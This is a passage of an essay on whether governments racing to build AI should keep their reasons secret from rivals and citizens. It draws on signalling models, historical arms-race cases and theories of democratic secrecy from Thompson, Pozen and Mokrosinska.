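Suppose a rival scores a leader's possible reasons for racing from 0, for harmless, to 100, for a plan to dominate, and thinks every score equally likely. Suppose also that leaders can prove their reasons and want to look as harmless as possible. If every leader kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 50, so any leader with a score below 50 would do better by speaking up. Once those leaders have spoken, the silent ones average 75, so leaders between 50 and 75 speak up too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only leaders with the very worst reasons have nothing to gain by speaking,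 and the rival assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent.

A rival's inference from silence stops short of the worst case if some leaders have another reason to be secretive. Suppose half of them can't explain themselves, whatever their reasons for racing, perhaps because of secrecy laws. The rest stay silent only if the truth is worse than what the rival assumes about silent leaders. The rival's assumption then settles at about 59 instead of 100. If nine in ten can't explain themselves, it settles at about 51, and the rival learns almost nothing from silence. The inference also weakens when leaders can't prove what they say, because a harmless leader then gains little by speaking. A rival that doesn't know there is anything to explain won't draw the inference at all.

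Governments keep military plans secret and AI companies guard their methods, so a rival learns little from silence about either. But American leaders have talked for years about their reasons for racing. If they suddenly stopped, officials in Beijing would want to know what had changed.

How a rival interprets silence also depends on how easily the leader could have spoken. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) concludes that soldiers and leaders have historically found many easy ways to reveal their capabilities credibly. A rival can therefore reasonably ask why a government has not done so. Reasons are harder to prove than capabilities, so a leader has a better excuse for keeping quiet about reasons.

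### Why governments keep rivals guessing

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) offers an explanation for why governments spend heavily on secrecy. In its models, two states start with no secrets from each other. Each invests in its military, and then they bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on how much each has invested. Meirowitz and Sartori show that both states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

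If a state always armed to a predictable level and its rival always made concessions to match, the state could save money by secretly arming less and still get the concessions. The rival would learn to doubt the state's strength and would sometimes refuse to concede. Meirowitz and Sartori think such incentives help explain why states so often disagree about the balance of power.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach a related result about preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. In their model, as Monteiro summarizes it in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, peace always prevails if the adversary can see perfectly whether a state is making a large military investment. The state doesn't invest because it knows that doing so would provoke an attack. War becomes possible only when the adversary is unsure whether the state is investing.

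These models show that a government can have a selfish motive for secrecy even when secrecy makes everyone less safe. They are about military strength, so they don't show that hiding reasons is dangerous, but the same could be true of secrecy about the conditions for slowing down. A government that published the least it would accept in return for a pause might be offered no more than that. It could prefer to stay vague to get a better deal, whether or not vagueness calmed anyone.

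### Germany explains its fleet

In June 1900, Germany adopted a naval law that provided for 38 battleships, twice as many as it had planned two years earlier. An official memorandum explained that Germany needed a fleet so strong that even "the adversary with the greatest sea-power" would endanger its own position by going to war with Germany. This reasoning became known as the risk theory. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915), a British wartime book, reprints the memorandum.

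The greatest sea power was obviously Britain, but the German government kept part of its reasoning private. An internal draft from February 1900, translated as the Imperial Naval Office's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), named England and predicted that the German battle fleet would grow from one-third to two-thirds of the strength of England's. The officials who wrote it thought Britain couldn't expand its fleet as quickly because it had so many old ships to replace. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, believed that Britain would need 90 battleships to be sure of beating 60 German ones, and could neither afford nor crew that many, according to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?*

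The German government publicized its case for the fleet mainly to win over Germans. German History in Documents and Images' *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion* (1900) describes a News Office, set up in 1897, that planted newspaper articles and paid professors to speak in favour of the fleet. Hurd thought this kind of talk, more than anything Germany did, had forced other powers to enlarge their navies.

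His own figures fit that claim badly. Britain laid down 13 battleships in the three financial years before 1900–01, but only 7 in the three years starting with 1900–01. It laid down 14 large armoured cruisers in each period. The big increase came nine years after the memorandum, when Britain went from 2 battleships in 1908–09 to 8 in 1909–10.

Britain may have been slow to respond because it was watching other countries. Many historians now think that France and Russia worried the British navy more than Germany did until 1906. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* disputes this, citing evidence that British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both fleets and was therefore free to consider Germany. If France and Russia did matter more, we can learn little from the weak response in 1900 about how a government reacts when the rival it fears most states its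 reasons.

The British remembered the memorandum. In August 1912, the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, prepared a secret paper for the Canadian prime minister. *I have found the Most Perfectly British Thing Ever*, a web forum post by MKSheppard, reproduces the paper from an official history of the Canadian navy. The Admiralty quoted the risk theory as an "explicit declaration" of what the fleet was for. It accepted the hostile part of this explanation but refused to believe that Germany wanted only to ensure that a war would be damaging for Britain, because Germany kept its battleships close to Britain instead of sending cruisers around the world to protect trade, and had designed even its torpedo boats for attack.

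The same paper contains some of the best evidence in favour of keeping quiet. The Admiralty suspected that German leaders had foreseen the whole expansion in 1900 but announced it in instalments. It thought neighbouring countries "might well have been shocked had the whole scheme been announced at once". If that was right, silence gained Germany several years. But this was a guess in a document meant to justify naval spending, and the Admiralty attributed the instalments mainly to Germany's limited money and harbours. Germany had also published its reason for wanting a fleet, so it would have been hiding only the fleet's planned size.

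### The ships Germany ordered early

Britain then tried restraint. It began 4 large warships in 1905, 3 in each of the next two years and 2 in 1908, while Germany went from 2 a year to 4. In the autumn of 1908, British officials learned that Germany had promised contracts for ships that were not due to be ordered until April 1909.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the British knew. A Berlin newspaper reported the early orders on October 13, and the British naval attaché confirmed them. In February 1909, Trevor Dawson, an arms company executive who gathered intelligence for the navy, was turned away from the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. He walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a battleship. He later reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying about as much nickel for six months as the main British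 arms firms used in a year.

By March 1909, the British feared that Germany would have 17 or even 21 dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of battleship, by the spring of 1912, against 18 of their own. They had previously expected Germany to have at most 13. On March 16, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that "we do not know, as we thought we did" how fast Germany was building. According to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, he asked for four large ships and the power to order four more. Britain built all eight, but Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

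Tirpitz admitted at the end of March that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had wanted a better price and that the ships would not be finished any sooner, which proved true. The British had probably heard a similar explanation the previous August, when the departing attaché, Philip Dumas, returned to London. Dumas later recalled telling the navy's senior admiral, John Fisher, that the Germans were building early "almost wholly for business purposes", to avoid laying off workers, and a letter Fisher wrote at the time supports his account. The Admiralty nevertheless assumed that Germany was hostile and trying to deceive it.

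The British seem to have inferred from Germany's silence that it had something to hide, because it normally followed a published timetable and had secretly departed from it. But Tirpitz had also always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and after he was caught, the British stopped believing his assurances about when the ships would be finished. "We must have a large margin against lying", Fisher wrote. Tirpitz might have lost less trust if he had simply refused to discuss the timetable.

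Seligmann's evidence lets us compare several possible causes of the 1909 panic. Germany's stated reasons had not changed since 1900, so they can't explain it. German capacity had grown, but the British already knew that. McKenna told the Commons on March 29 (Hansard also records his answer) that the Admiralty had known about the larger shipyards and gun factories since the winter of 1907–08 but had seen no sign that Germany meant to build early. The early orders were the new information. Germany had also openly raised its programme to four large ships in 1908, which alone would have justified some increase in British building.

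Candour might not have been enough to prevent the scare. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote of the Germans that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or intended. On that view, the factories were alarming whatever anyone said about them. The British also overestimated how fast those factories worked, because they knew little about the slow deliveries of armour plate and the German navy's cumbersome procurement rules. Germany could have corrected that mistake only by revealing its weaknesses, which governments rarely want to do.

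Some historians have argued that the Admiralty exploited the German threat to get more money. Seligmann disagrees, pointing out that officials expressed the same fears in private letters and that an internal navy document from 1913 still described the early contracts as fact.

### The race against a German bomb

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on August 2, 1939, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, so they clearly had the knowledge to start a bomb project. Germany had announced no such project, and outsiders could not easily find out how far Germany had got.

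It did not get far. In 1942, German officials decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb during the war, while the American effort, the Manhattan Project, was becoming an enormous industrial programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about German progress was part of the reason the Americans put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt had died in 1945.)

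The Americans could not have learned much from German silence, because every country at war hides its weapons research. They prepared for the worst because even a one-in-ten chance of Hitler getting an atomic bomb would have been good reason to hurry. A German denial would have made no difference, since nobody would have believed it. The case suggests that secrecy about progress can drive a race even when the silence isn't suspicious, as long as the stakes are high enough. But fear of Germany doesn't explain everything, since the Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

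American secrecy was more revealing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on fission in open journals until the Americans began concealing theirs around 1940. Because physicists normally published such work, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly concluded from the lack of American papers alone that the research had become secret. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work, so Flyorov's letter was not the only thing that persuaded the government.

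### Khrushchev's missiles

In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped that the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind, stay out of an arms race and give in to Soviet demands.

The boasts were believable partly because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957. By then, the US Air Force was privately estimating that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. American politicians complained of a "missile gap", and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961, American officials learned that the United States was ahead, with about 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4.

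Khrushchev boasted publicly about Soviet missiles and concealed how few there were. Silence about the missiles would probably have alarmed Americans less than the boasts did, which supports the argument for secrecy. But Sputnik would still have frightened them, and proof that there were only four missiles would have reassured them more than silence. Khrushchev did not want to provide that proof because he meant the boasts to make up for the weakness.

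It is also unclear how much the mistaken belief in a missile gap contributed to the American build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and over nine-tenths of them arrived after officials knew the belief was false. Some had been ordered before then, but officials could have cancelled many of the others. A programme that already has factories, budgets and supporters may continue even after the belief that started it is corrected.

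On October 21, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the U.S. deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the true nuclear balance. He said the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as the forces the Soviets could attack with. After that, Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength. The following year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the inferiority Gilpatric had exposed. Gilpatric's statement was accurate, but it may have pushed the weaker side into taking a terrible risk.

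### Dropping the name "Made in China 2025"

The governments discussed so far spoke openly or kept quiet from the start, but China tried going quiet after it had published its plans. In May 2015, its State Council released Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robotics, aircraft and advanced information technology, and to rely less on foreign suppliers. The Trump administration cited the plan at length in the March 2018 report that it used to justify tariffs. Chinese officials and state media then began to avoid the name. Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned it in earlier annual reports to the legislature but left it out in March 2019.

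The policy continued under other names. China kept funding its chip industry, and later plans kept the goal of technological self-reliance. American officials could see the subsidies without the slogan. The United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019 and imposed much broader chip controls in 2022.

Washington might have acted sooner or more harshly if Chinese leaders had kept using the name. But Americans had already read the plan, and the sudden silence gave them no evidence that China had abandoned it. An American president who stopped talking about winning the AI race would likewise give China no evidence that the United States had stopped trying to win.

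### Secrets that did not start a race

South Africa's nuclear programme is a better example for defenders of secrecy. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the country worked on nuclear weapons from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. It put secrecy ahead of speed. When South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, the United States grew suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. But no rival started a bomb programme in response, and other governments did not realize how far South Africa had got.

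| Case | What the government said | What it hid | What rivals believed | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German naval law, 1900 | It wanted a fleet that Britain would not risk fighting | Its expectation that Britain could not keep up | Germany was one of several naval rivals | Britain laid down fewer battleships for three years |
| Naval scare, 1908–09 | It was following a published timetable | Two early contracts | 17 to 21 German dreadnoughts by 1912; there were 10 | Britain ordered 8 battleships, up from 2 |
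| German bomb, 1939–45 | Nothing | How little progress it had made | Germany might get the bomb first | The United States built one |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | It was mass-producing missiles | It had only 4 in 1961 | Hundreds of missiles as early as 1959 | The United States built 40 by 1961 and over 1,000 by 1965 |
| Made in China 2025, 2015–19 | It would upgrade ten industries; later it dropped the name | Little, since the spending went on | The policy had not changed | The United States imposed tariffs and export controls |
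| South African bomb, 1971–90 | It refused inspections | Six weapons | It might have a weapons programme | The United States stopped fuel exports; no race followed |

The worst overestimates, of German ships, German atomic research and Soviet missiles, all happened when a government hid or misrepresented its capabilities. This is evidence against the idea that silence generally calms rivals. But none of these governments hid only its reasons while letting rivals see everything else, which is what the argument for secrecy proposes for AI. The nearest comparison is the part of the risk theory that Germany kept secret. The British inferred a hostile version of that part from the ships.

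South Africa's silence worked under unusual conditions. Its six nuclear bombs were easy to hide, and its neighbours could not have built their own even if they had known about them. By contrast, China and the United States can both build advanced AI, and each can see much of what the other is building.

These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about naval scares and missile gaps because they were dramatic. A secret that kept a rival calm leaves much less to write about, and the world learned the full story of the South African bombs only because President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993. Public statements that rivals ignored are just as easy to overlook. A fairer test would list all major weapons programmes and record what each government said about its reasons before checking which programmes led to a race.

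## Thompson's proposal that secrecy be publicly authorized

Even if openly explaining the reasons for a race made it somewhat more dangerous, the argument for secrecy would still need its last premise, that this harm outweighs what citizens lose when leaders hide their reasons. How much they lose depends on the kind of secrecy. Dennis Thompson argued that a democracy can legitimately keep some secrets if it decides openly which kinds to keep. He developed this view with Amy Gutmann in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) and on his own in the article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999).

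### What secrecy takes from citizens

Citizens who don't know what officials are doing can't ask them to justify it, and can't consent to it or refuse. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, adds that secrecy prevents debate when people most need it, when they disagree about whether there is an emergency and how much secrecy it calls for. Her example is the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agency had to judge how much danger the country faced and how much privacy people should give up for safety. Reasonable people disagree about both, but the secrecy prevented them from debating either.

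Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, points out that secrecy also hurts officials, because outsiders who have never heard of a plan can't offer the facts or objections that would have improved it. A small group of like-minded officials can then talk itself into a bad decision.

Yet "some democratic policies require secrecy", as Thompson put it, because publicity would make them less effective or impossible. Police can't infiltrate a gang after announcing which of its members are undercover officers. If a finance ministry announces a devaluation in advance, people will sell the currency before it happens. Citizens might want the government to do these things, but it can't ask them to approve a particular operation without ruining it. According to Pozen, Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

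Thompson's proposal gives citizens something they can accept or reject. Officials could instead try to avoid the difficulty by assuming that citizens would have agreed if asked, and Thompson thought this might often be true. But the officials who make the assumption also benefit from it, and nobody can correct them if they are wrong.

### Keeping the content secret and the policy public

Thompson separates first-order secrecy, which means withholding the content of a decision or policy, from second-order publicity, which means openness about the secrecy itself. As Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, sets out his view, second-order publicity has these requirements:

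- Officials admit that they are keeping secrets in a certain area.
- They give their reasons for secrecy in general terms.
- They make known the procedure by which they adopt and carry out secret policies.

Police chiefs who meet these requirements don't have to name an undercover officer, but they must disclose that they use undercover officers, why the officers' identities must stay secret, and who approves an operation. Gutmann and Thompson similarly allow secrets about particular sources and targets but not about a government's larger plans and goals.

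This proposal requires officials to give their reasons for keeping a policy secret, which can differ from their reasons for the policy itself. A police chief can explain why suspects mustn't learn about a wiretap without explaining why the police suspect a particular person.

Making a rule about secrecy public allows citizens to approve it, but does not mean that they have. A government could announce the rule and ignore everyone who objected, so citizens also need some way to change it, such as an election, a lawsuit or a vote in the legislature.

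### A wiretap from authorization to review

American law on wiretapping suspected spies shows how this can work. Pozen divides such arrangements into three moments he calls Time One, Time Two and Time Three.

At Time One, the public decides how much secrecy to accept. For example, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after an open debate. Under the act, the government normally needs approval from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. Anyone can understand why the court works in secret, since a spy who knows about a wiretap will stop using the phone. Voters who thought the act allowed too much could press Congress to change it.

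At Time Two, officials use the power. Suppose the FBI suspects an embassy employee and asks the court for permission to wiretap the employee's calls. A judge can refuse if the evidence is too weak. The public doesn't learn the employee's name or even that the FBI has asked, so it can't judge whether this wiretap is a good idea.

At Time Three, others review what the officials did. The government publishes the number of applications and orders each year. Since 2008, the Attorney General has also had to give four congressional committees any court decision that includes a significant interpretation of the act. If the numbers suddenly rise or the committees think the court has stretched the act, Congress can amend it.

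Citizens may never hear about the embassy employee. They approved a rule without knowing every use of it, and can withdraw approval if the results look bad. How well this works depends on how much they learn at Time Three.

### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter-sounding standard in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. For instance, a large state that planned to absorb its small neighbours couldn't say so, because they would unite against it. Kant's test is a thought experiment and doesn't require anyone to publish anything, whereas Thompson wants officials to publish the general policy and let citizens respond. The result of Kant's test also depends heavily on the wording of the maxim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains,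 police can't announce that they will raid the local mafia on a certain day, but this doesn't make the raid unjust. They could announce that they keep the dates of raids secret. Thompson's proposal has a similar weakness, since "we keep secrets that protect the nation" is general enough to cover almost anything. But his proposal deals better with powerful states. A state too strong to resist could announce its plans to conquer its neighbours and still succeed, so the plans might pass Kant's test, but citizens could still reject them under Thompson's proposal.

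The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He thought an action could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because other people might follow the example badly. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Thompson could sometimes accept a secret action, but only if the policy allowing such secrecy was public.

### Deep and shallow secrets

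Gutmann and Thompson call a secret deep when citizens don't know it exists, and shallow when they know it exists but not what it contains. Citizens can at least challenge the people who keep a shallow secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had earlier drawn the same distinction for private dealings such as contracts.

Pozen turns the distinction into a scale. A secret becomes shallower as more people and more kinds of people learn of it, as they learn more about it, and as they learn of it sooner. A CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister is a very deep secret if only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers adds few people but makes the secret much shallower, because the lawyers' job is to enforce laws against such killings and they may try to stop the plot. Telling the whole country the day after the killing makes much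 less difference, because by then nobody can influence the decision.

The depth of a secret also depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was secretly developing weapons, but few could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Pozen therefore asks whether what people knew gave them real notice of what officials were hiding.

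By that standard, the Bush administration's surveillance after the September 11 attacks was a deep secret. The president let the NSA listen to some Americans' international calls without the court approval that the 1978 act required. A citizen who read the act carefully would have concluded that this wasn't happening, so a public rule that officials secretly ignore can leave people worse informed than no rule.

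Pozen gives several reasons why he thinks deep secrets are worse. Officials usually don't need them to speak freely. Everyone knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and they can still be frank because nobody else hears what they say. Deep secrets also prevent meaningful consent. Voters can sensibly agree in advance to remain ignorant for a while, but not to activities that they could never have imagined and may never hear about. He compares agreeing to such activities to voting to give up the right to vote.

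Pozen suspects that the deepest secrets may be more likely to leak when fewer people know them, although the opposite is generally true of secrets. An official who objects to a shallow secret can complain to other departments or to Congress without revealing its content, but one who objects to a deep secret may have nobody to complain to except a journalist. He thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the Justice Department, phoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's surveillance. Shallow secrets tend to come out gradually, as outsiders piece together clues, so officials have time to respond. When a deep secret comes out, it tends to do so all at once, and people are angrier because they had no warning.

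Tamm is only one example, and nobody can count the deep secrets that never leaked. Despite its size, the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public until the bombing of Hiroshima. Stalin, through his spies, knew more about it than almost any American voter did. If a government justifies deep secrecy by the need to keep information from a rival, it matters whether the rival lacks that information or the secrecy only keeps it from voters.

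Thompson accepted that for certain policies even a general admission would defeat the purpose, so these may still need deep secrecy. Pozen suggests the assassination plot and an outbreak of a new virus that health officials don't yet understand and fear will cause panic. Secrecy might lead to a better result in both cases, but the officials would be deciding by themselves what counts as better. Disease experts know more than other people about how a virus spreads, but they have no special skill in weighing the harm of panic against people's interest in protecting themselves.

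A government can sometimes avoid a deep secret by being open about a more general rule. For example, American agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The agency keeps secret whether the document exists, but people know that agencies give such answers and can debate when they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a rule is compatible with Kant's test if the public can discuss the grounds for refusing and there are procedural checks.

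### When people approve a rule but not its use

Thompson conceded in 1987 that people who judge a policy in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. The phone records programme that Snowden revealed is an example. The Patriot Act of 2001, a public law, let the government obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the surveillance court secretly accepted that the phone records of millions of ordinary Americans could count as relevant. The government was following a known procedure, had obvious general reasons for secrecy and had a judge's approval, but hardly anyone who read the act would have expected this use of it. After the leak, a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never allowed the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015.

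Defenders of Thompson's proposal could reply that the government had hidden part of the general policy. It could have published the court's interpretation of "relevant" without naming any suspects. Pozen had already recommended in 2010 that officials report how they interpret the law, because presidents' views of what the law allows are a good guide to what they will do. The 2015 law that ended the programme requires the government to review the court's significant decisions and publish as much of them as it can.

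This reply helps with new interpretations of old rules, but no legislature can list in advance everything that might later surprise people. Pozen admits this, and adds that long lists of required reports would burden Congress as well as the officials who write them. He mentions Sweden's official register of government documents, which lets outsiders see which documents exist even when they can't read them. An official determined to hide something could leave it off the register, but a reporting rule would make that omission illegal, so the official would be easier to punish if the truth came out.

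### Whether citizens must know what they authorize

Mokrosinska thinks the authorization problem that Thompson is trying to solve doesn't exist. Her argument starts from the way laws bind people. Drivers have to obey a speed limit because a legislature with the right to set one has done so, even if they think the limit is too low. Philosophers call such authority content-independent, meaning that the obligation comes from who made the rule and how, not from the rule's merits. If citizens don't have to judge a policy for it to have authority, she argues, they don't have to know what it says either. They authorize officials to make decisions by certain procedures and within certain limits, such as respect for equality. A secret decision that meets these conditions can have as much authority as a public one.

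One objection is that a secret rule can't guide anyone's behaviour. Mokrosinska replies that many policies aren't meant to guide the general public. A foreign intelligence programme, for example, is meant to guide intelligence officers, who know about it.

The fact that citizens don't have to judge a policy does not easily justify making them unable to judge it. Most people never read the laws that bind them, but journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians do, and they can warn everyone else when something is wrong. They can't do this for a policy that nobody outside the government can read. Mokrosinska could answer that such warnings concern accountability rather than authority. But in a companion article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), she says that a democratic state has authority only if its decision-makers can be held to account. If so, a secret that undermines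 accountability also threatens the state's authority.

She is also closer to Thompson than she appears. In the companion article, she says that citizens must know and authorize the rules under which officials make policy, and she limits her defence to shallow secrets. By classifying a programme, a government tells people not to look into it, which it can't do if it conceals the programme's existence. Citizens also can't demand an account of something they have never heard of. So officials must still admit that they keep secrets and must still follow a known procedure. Her main departure from Thompson's requirements for authorization is that officials need not give their reasons.

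Mokrosinska returns to reasons when she discusses accountability, since citizens who know the reasons for secrecy can question them. But she thinks second-order publicity achieves only part of what accountability requires, because of the difficulty Thompson conceded, and that someone also has to look at the particular decisions.

### Pleas of necessity

A government might say it has no time to seek public authorization for secrecy because the country's survival is at stake. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project in this way, arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business. The last premise of the argument for secrecy also weighs a danger against the public's claim to know.

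In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska argues that necessity can't give officials the authority to keep such secrets. If secrecy becomes permissible once a threat is serious enough, officials can say of each new kind of threat that the existing threshold didn't anticipate it and should be lower. Laws that limit emergency powers have the same problem if officials can cite the emergency as a reason to set the limits aside.

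Her example is the British government's refusal to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings about the Iraq war. Ministers used a veto they were supposed to keep for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the country's freedom-of-information law, warned that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional.

A court or legislature can keep thresholds from slipping in this way by refusing to lower them. But it can refuse only if it knows what officials are doing, and it may not know if they are keeping a deep secret.

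Mokrosinska allows that people may later be glad that officials kept a secret. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls this vindication and distinguishes it from justification, which requires reasons that officials could have given in advance. As in cases of dirty hands, the action remains wrong even though nobody has reason to regret it. Officials who rely on vindication therefore act without authority and hope that the public will forgive them later. The public can't forgive what it never finds out about, so even this defence depends on eventual disclosure.

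### Later disclosure and closed committees

Many governments eventually release secrets. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, the Netherlands must declassify secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, and Poland must review classified documents every five years. An official who expects historians to read a file may behave better while writing it. But longer delays weaken accountability, because voters can't punish someone who left office decades ago or undo a decision whose consequences are already complete.

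A closed committee can act sooner. Its members, usually legislators, see the secret while there is still time to change the policy, but they don't tell the public. They often depend on the officials they oversee for information, and those officials can choose to hand over only what supports their case. Members of the governing party may also not want to embarrass their own ministers, and the public can't see whether the committee is doing its job.

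Even a conscientious overseer may not be able to do much. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the phone records. In 2011, he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, and the programme continued for another four years.

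Better design can reduce these problems. Mokrosinska describes a German oversight committee whose chair alternates between the majority and the opposition, so that a government can't always rely on its own side to protect it. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser suggests that a small group see the information first and have the power to pass it on to another group. The first group then has a reason to be careful, because others may examine its work. Keeping the groups small also weakens the excuse that sharing a secret will cause leaks. If officials still won't cooperate, a committee with the power to subpoena documents can compel them. In *Secret Government*, Brian Kogelmann goes further and argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only with specific kinds of outside checks and a careful method of choosing who takes part.

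Pozen cares more about the variety of people who know a secret than about their number, since a few people from different institutions may question a plan that a hundred colleagues from one agency would accept. When officials can't tell the public, he wants them to consult Congress or the courts. If that is impossible, they should consult other agencies, or at least debate the plan more seriously within their own. He objects least to a deep secret when disclosure would cause severe harm and officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and admit what they did as soon as they can.

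Adding another overseer always raises the question of who will check that one. Citizens can't do it by inspecting the secrets themselves, but they can replace overseers who fail and change the rules for oversight. To do that, they have to know that the secrets and the overseers exist, so closed committees can supplement second-order publicity but can't substitute for it.

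## Whether secrecy about AI race reasoning can meet Thompson's test

If a government took up Thompson's proposal and announced that it would stop explaining why it was racing to build AI, voters could keep the policy or vote out the officials responsible. But rivals would also hear the announcement.

### What an announcement of secrecy gives away

Even a secret that never leaks can give something away, because rivals can ask what sort of leader would want to keep it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a leader is racing. Leaders who are racing keep their plans secret 80 percent of the time, because they have more to hide, and other leaders do so 20 percent of the time. If the leader announces that its plans are secret, the rival should raise its estimate to

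(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The leader has hidden its plans and still told the rival much of what it wanted to know.

Now suppose an old law makes every leader keep such plans secret, whether or not they are racing. The rival sees secrecy either way, so its estimate stays at 50 percent.

This kind of standing rule doesn't always make racing less likely, though, because it also stops peaceful leaders from being open. Without the rule, a leader who chose openness would have lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is racing from 50 to 20 percent, even before the rival read the plans. With the payoffs used earlier for the stag hunt, a rival holds back only if that estimate is below a third. A rival that starts at 50 percent therefore races under the rule, but would have held back if a peaceful leader had been free to stay open. A rival that starts at 25 percent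 holds back under the rule, but without it, an announcement of secrecy would raise that rival's estimate to about 57 percent and lead it to race. So a standing rule protects existing trust but makes new trust harder to build, and Washington and Beijing have little existing trust to protect.

The rule also has to be binding. If presidents can waive it, peaceful ones will do so more often than racers, and rivals will again suspect those who don't. If 95 percent of racers and 60 percent of peaceful presidents kept to the rule, seeing a president keep to it would raise a rival's estimate of the probability that the president is racing from 50 to about 61 percent.

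A law that suddenly silenced American leaders would itself look suspicious. Congress could reduce this problem by having the law take effect after the next presidential election, since nobody yet knows who will be in office then.

The US government already has a rule of roughly the right kind for software flaws. In 2017 the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under this process, several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret and use it for spying. The charter lists what they should weigh, such as how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. Agencies find flaws all the time, so a foreign government that reads the charter learns nothing about any particular flaw.

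The decision to race is harder to hide in this way because it is a single decision. A rule can conceal one wiretap among hundreds, but the United States has few AI rivals. Standing secrecy would work better for information that officials produce routinely, whether conditions are good or bad, such as assessments of foreign AI projects or the results of security tests.

Lawmakers could try to hide the decision to race by writing a broader rule, such as one covering everything that affects national security. The broader the rule, the less a rival can infer from officials' use of it. But citizens would also have less idea of what they had approved.

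### What voters would have left to judge

Voters who approve a wiretapping law don't learn whose phones the government taps, but they know why it taps the phones of suspected spies. If a government hid its reasons for racing to build AI, voters would know why it was keeping a secret but not why it was building AI so fast, which they need to know to judge the policy.

Congress could pass a public law that let officials withhold their reasons for an AI programme. But if the programme risked catastrophe, the law would commit voters to running that risk for whatever reasons the officials turned out to have, including bad or commercial ones. Someone could defend such a law by pointing out that voters already pay for programmes whose purposes they never learn. The United States publishes how much it spends on intelligence each year but very little about what the money buys. However, anyone can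 read the laws that set out what the intelligence agencies are for, whereas this law would hide the reasons for the AI programme itself.

Not all race reasoning is equally important to voters. The following division tries to keep what they need and give up the rest.

| Part of the reasoning | What leaders may withhold | What citizens need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technical methods | Training methods and designs | Whether someone independent has checked any safety claims that rest on them |
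| Intelligence on rivals | Sources and raw reports | The conclusions, and how sure the analysts are |
| Capabilities | Details that would help attackers, until defenders have had time to act | What kinds of harm the systems could do |
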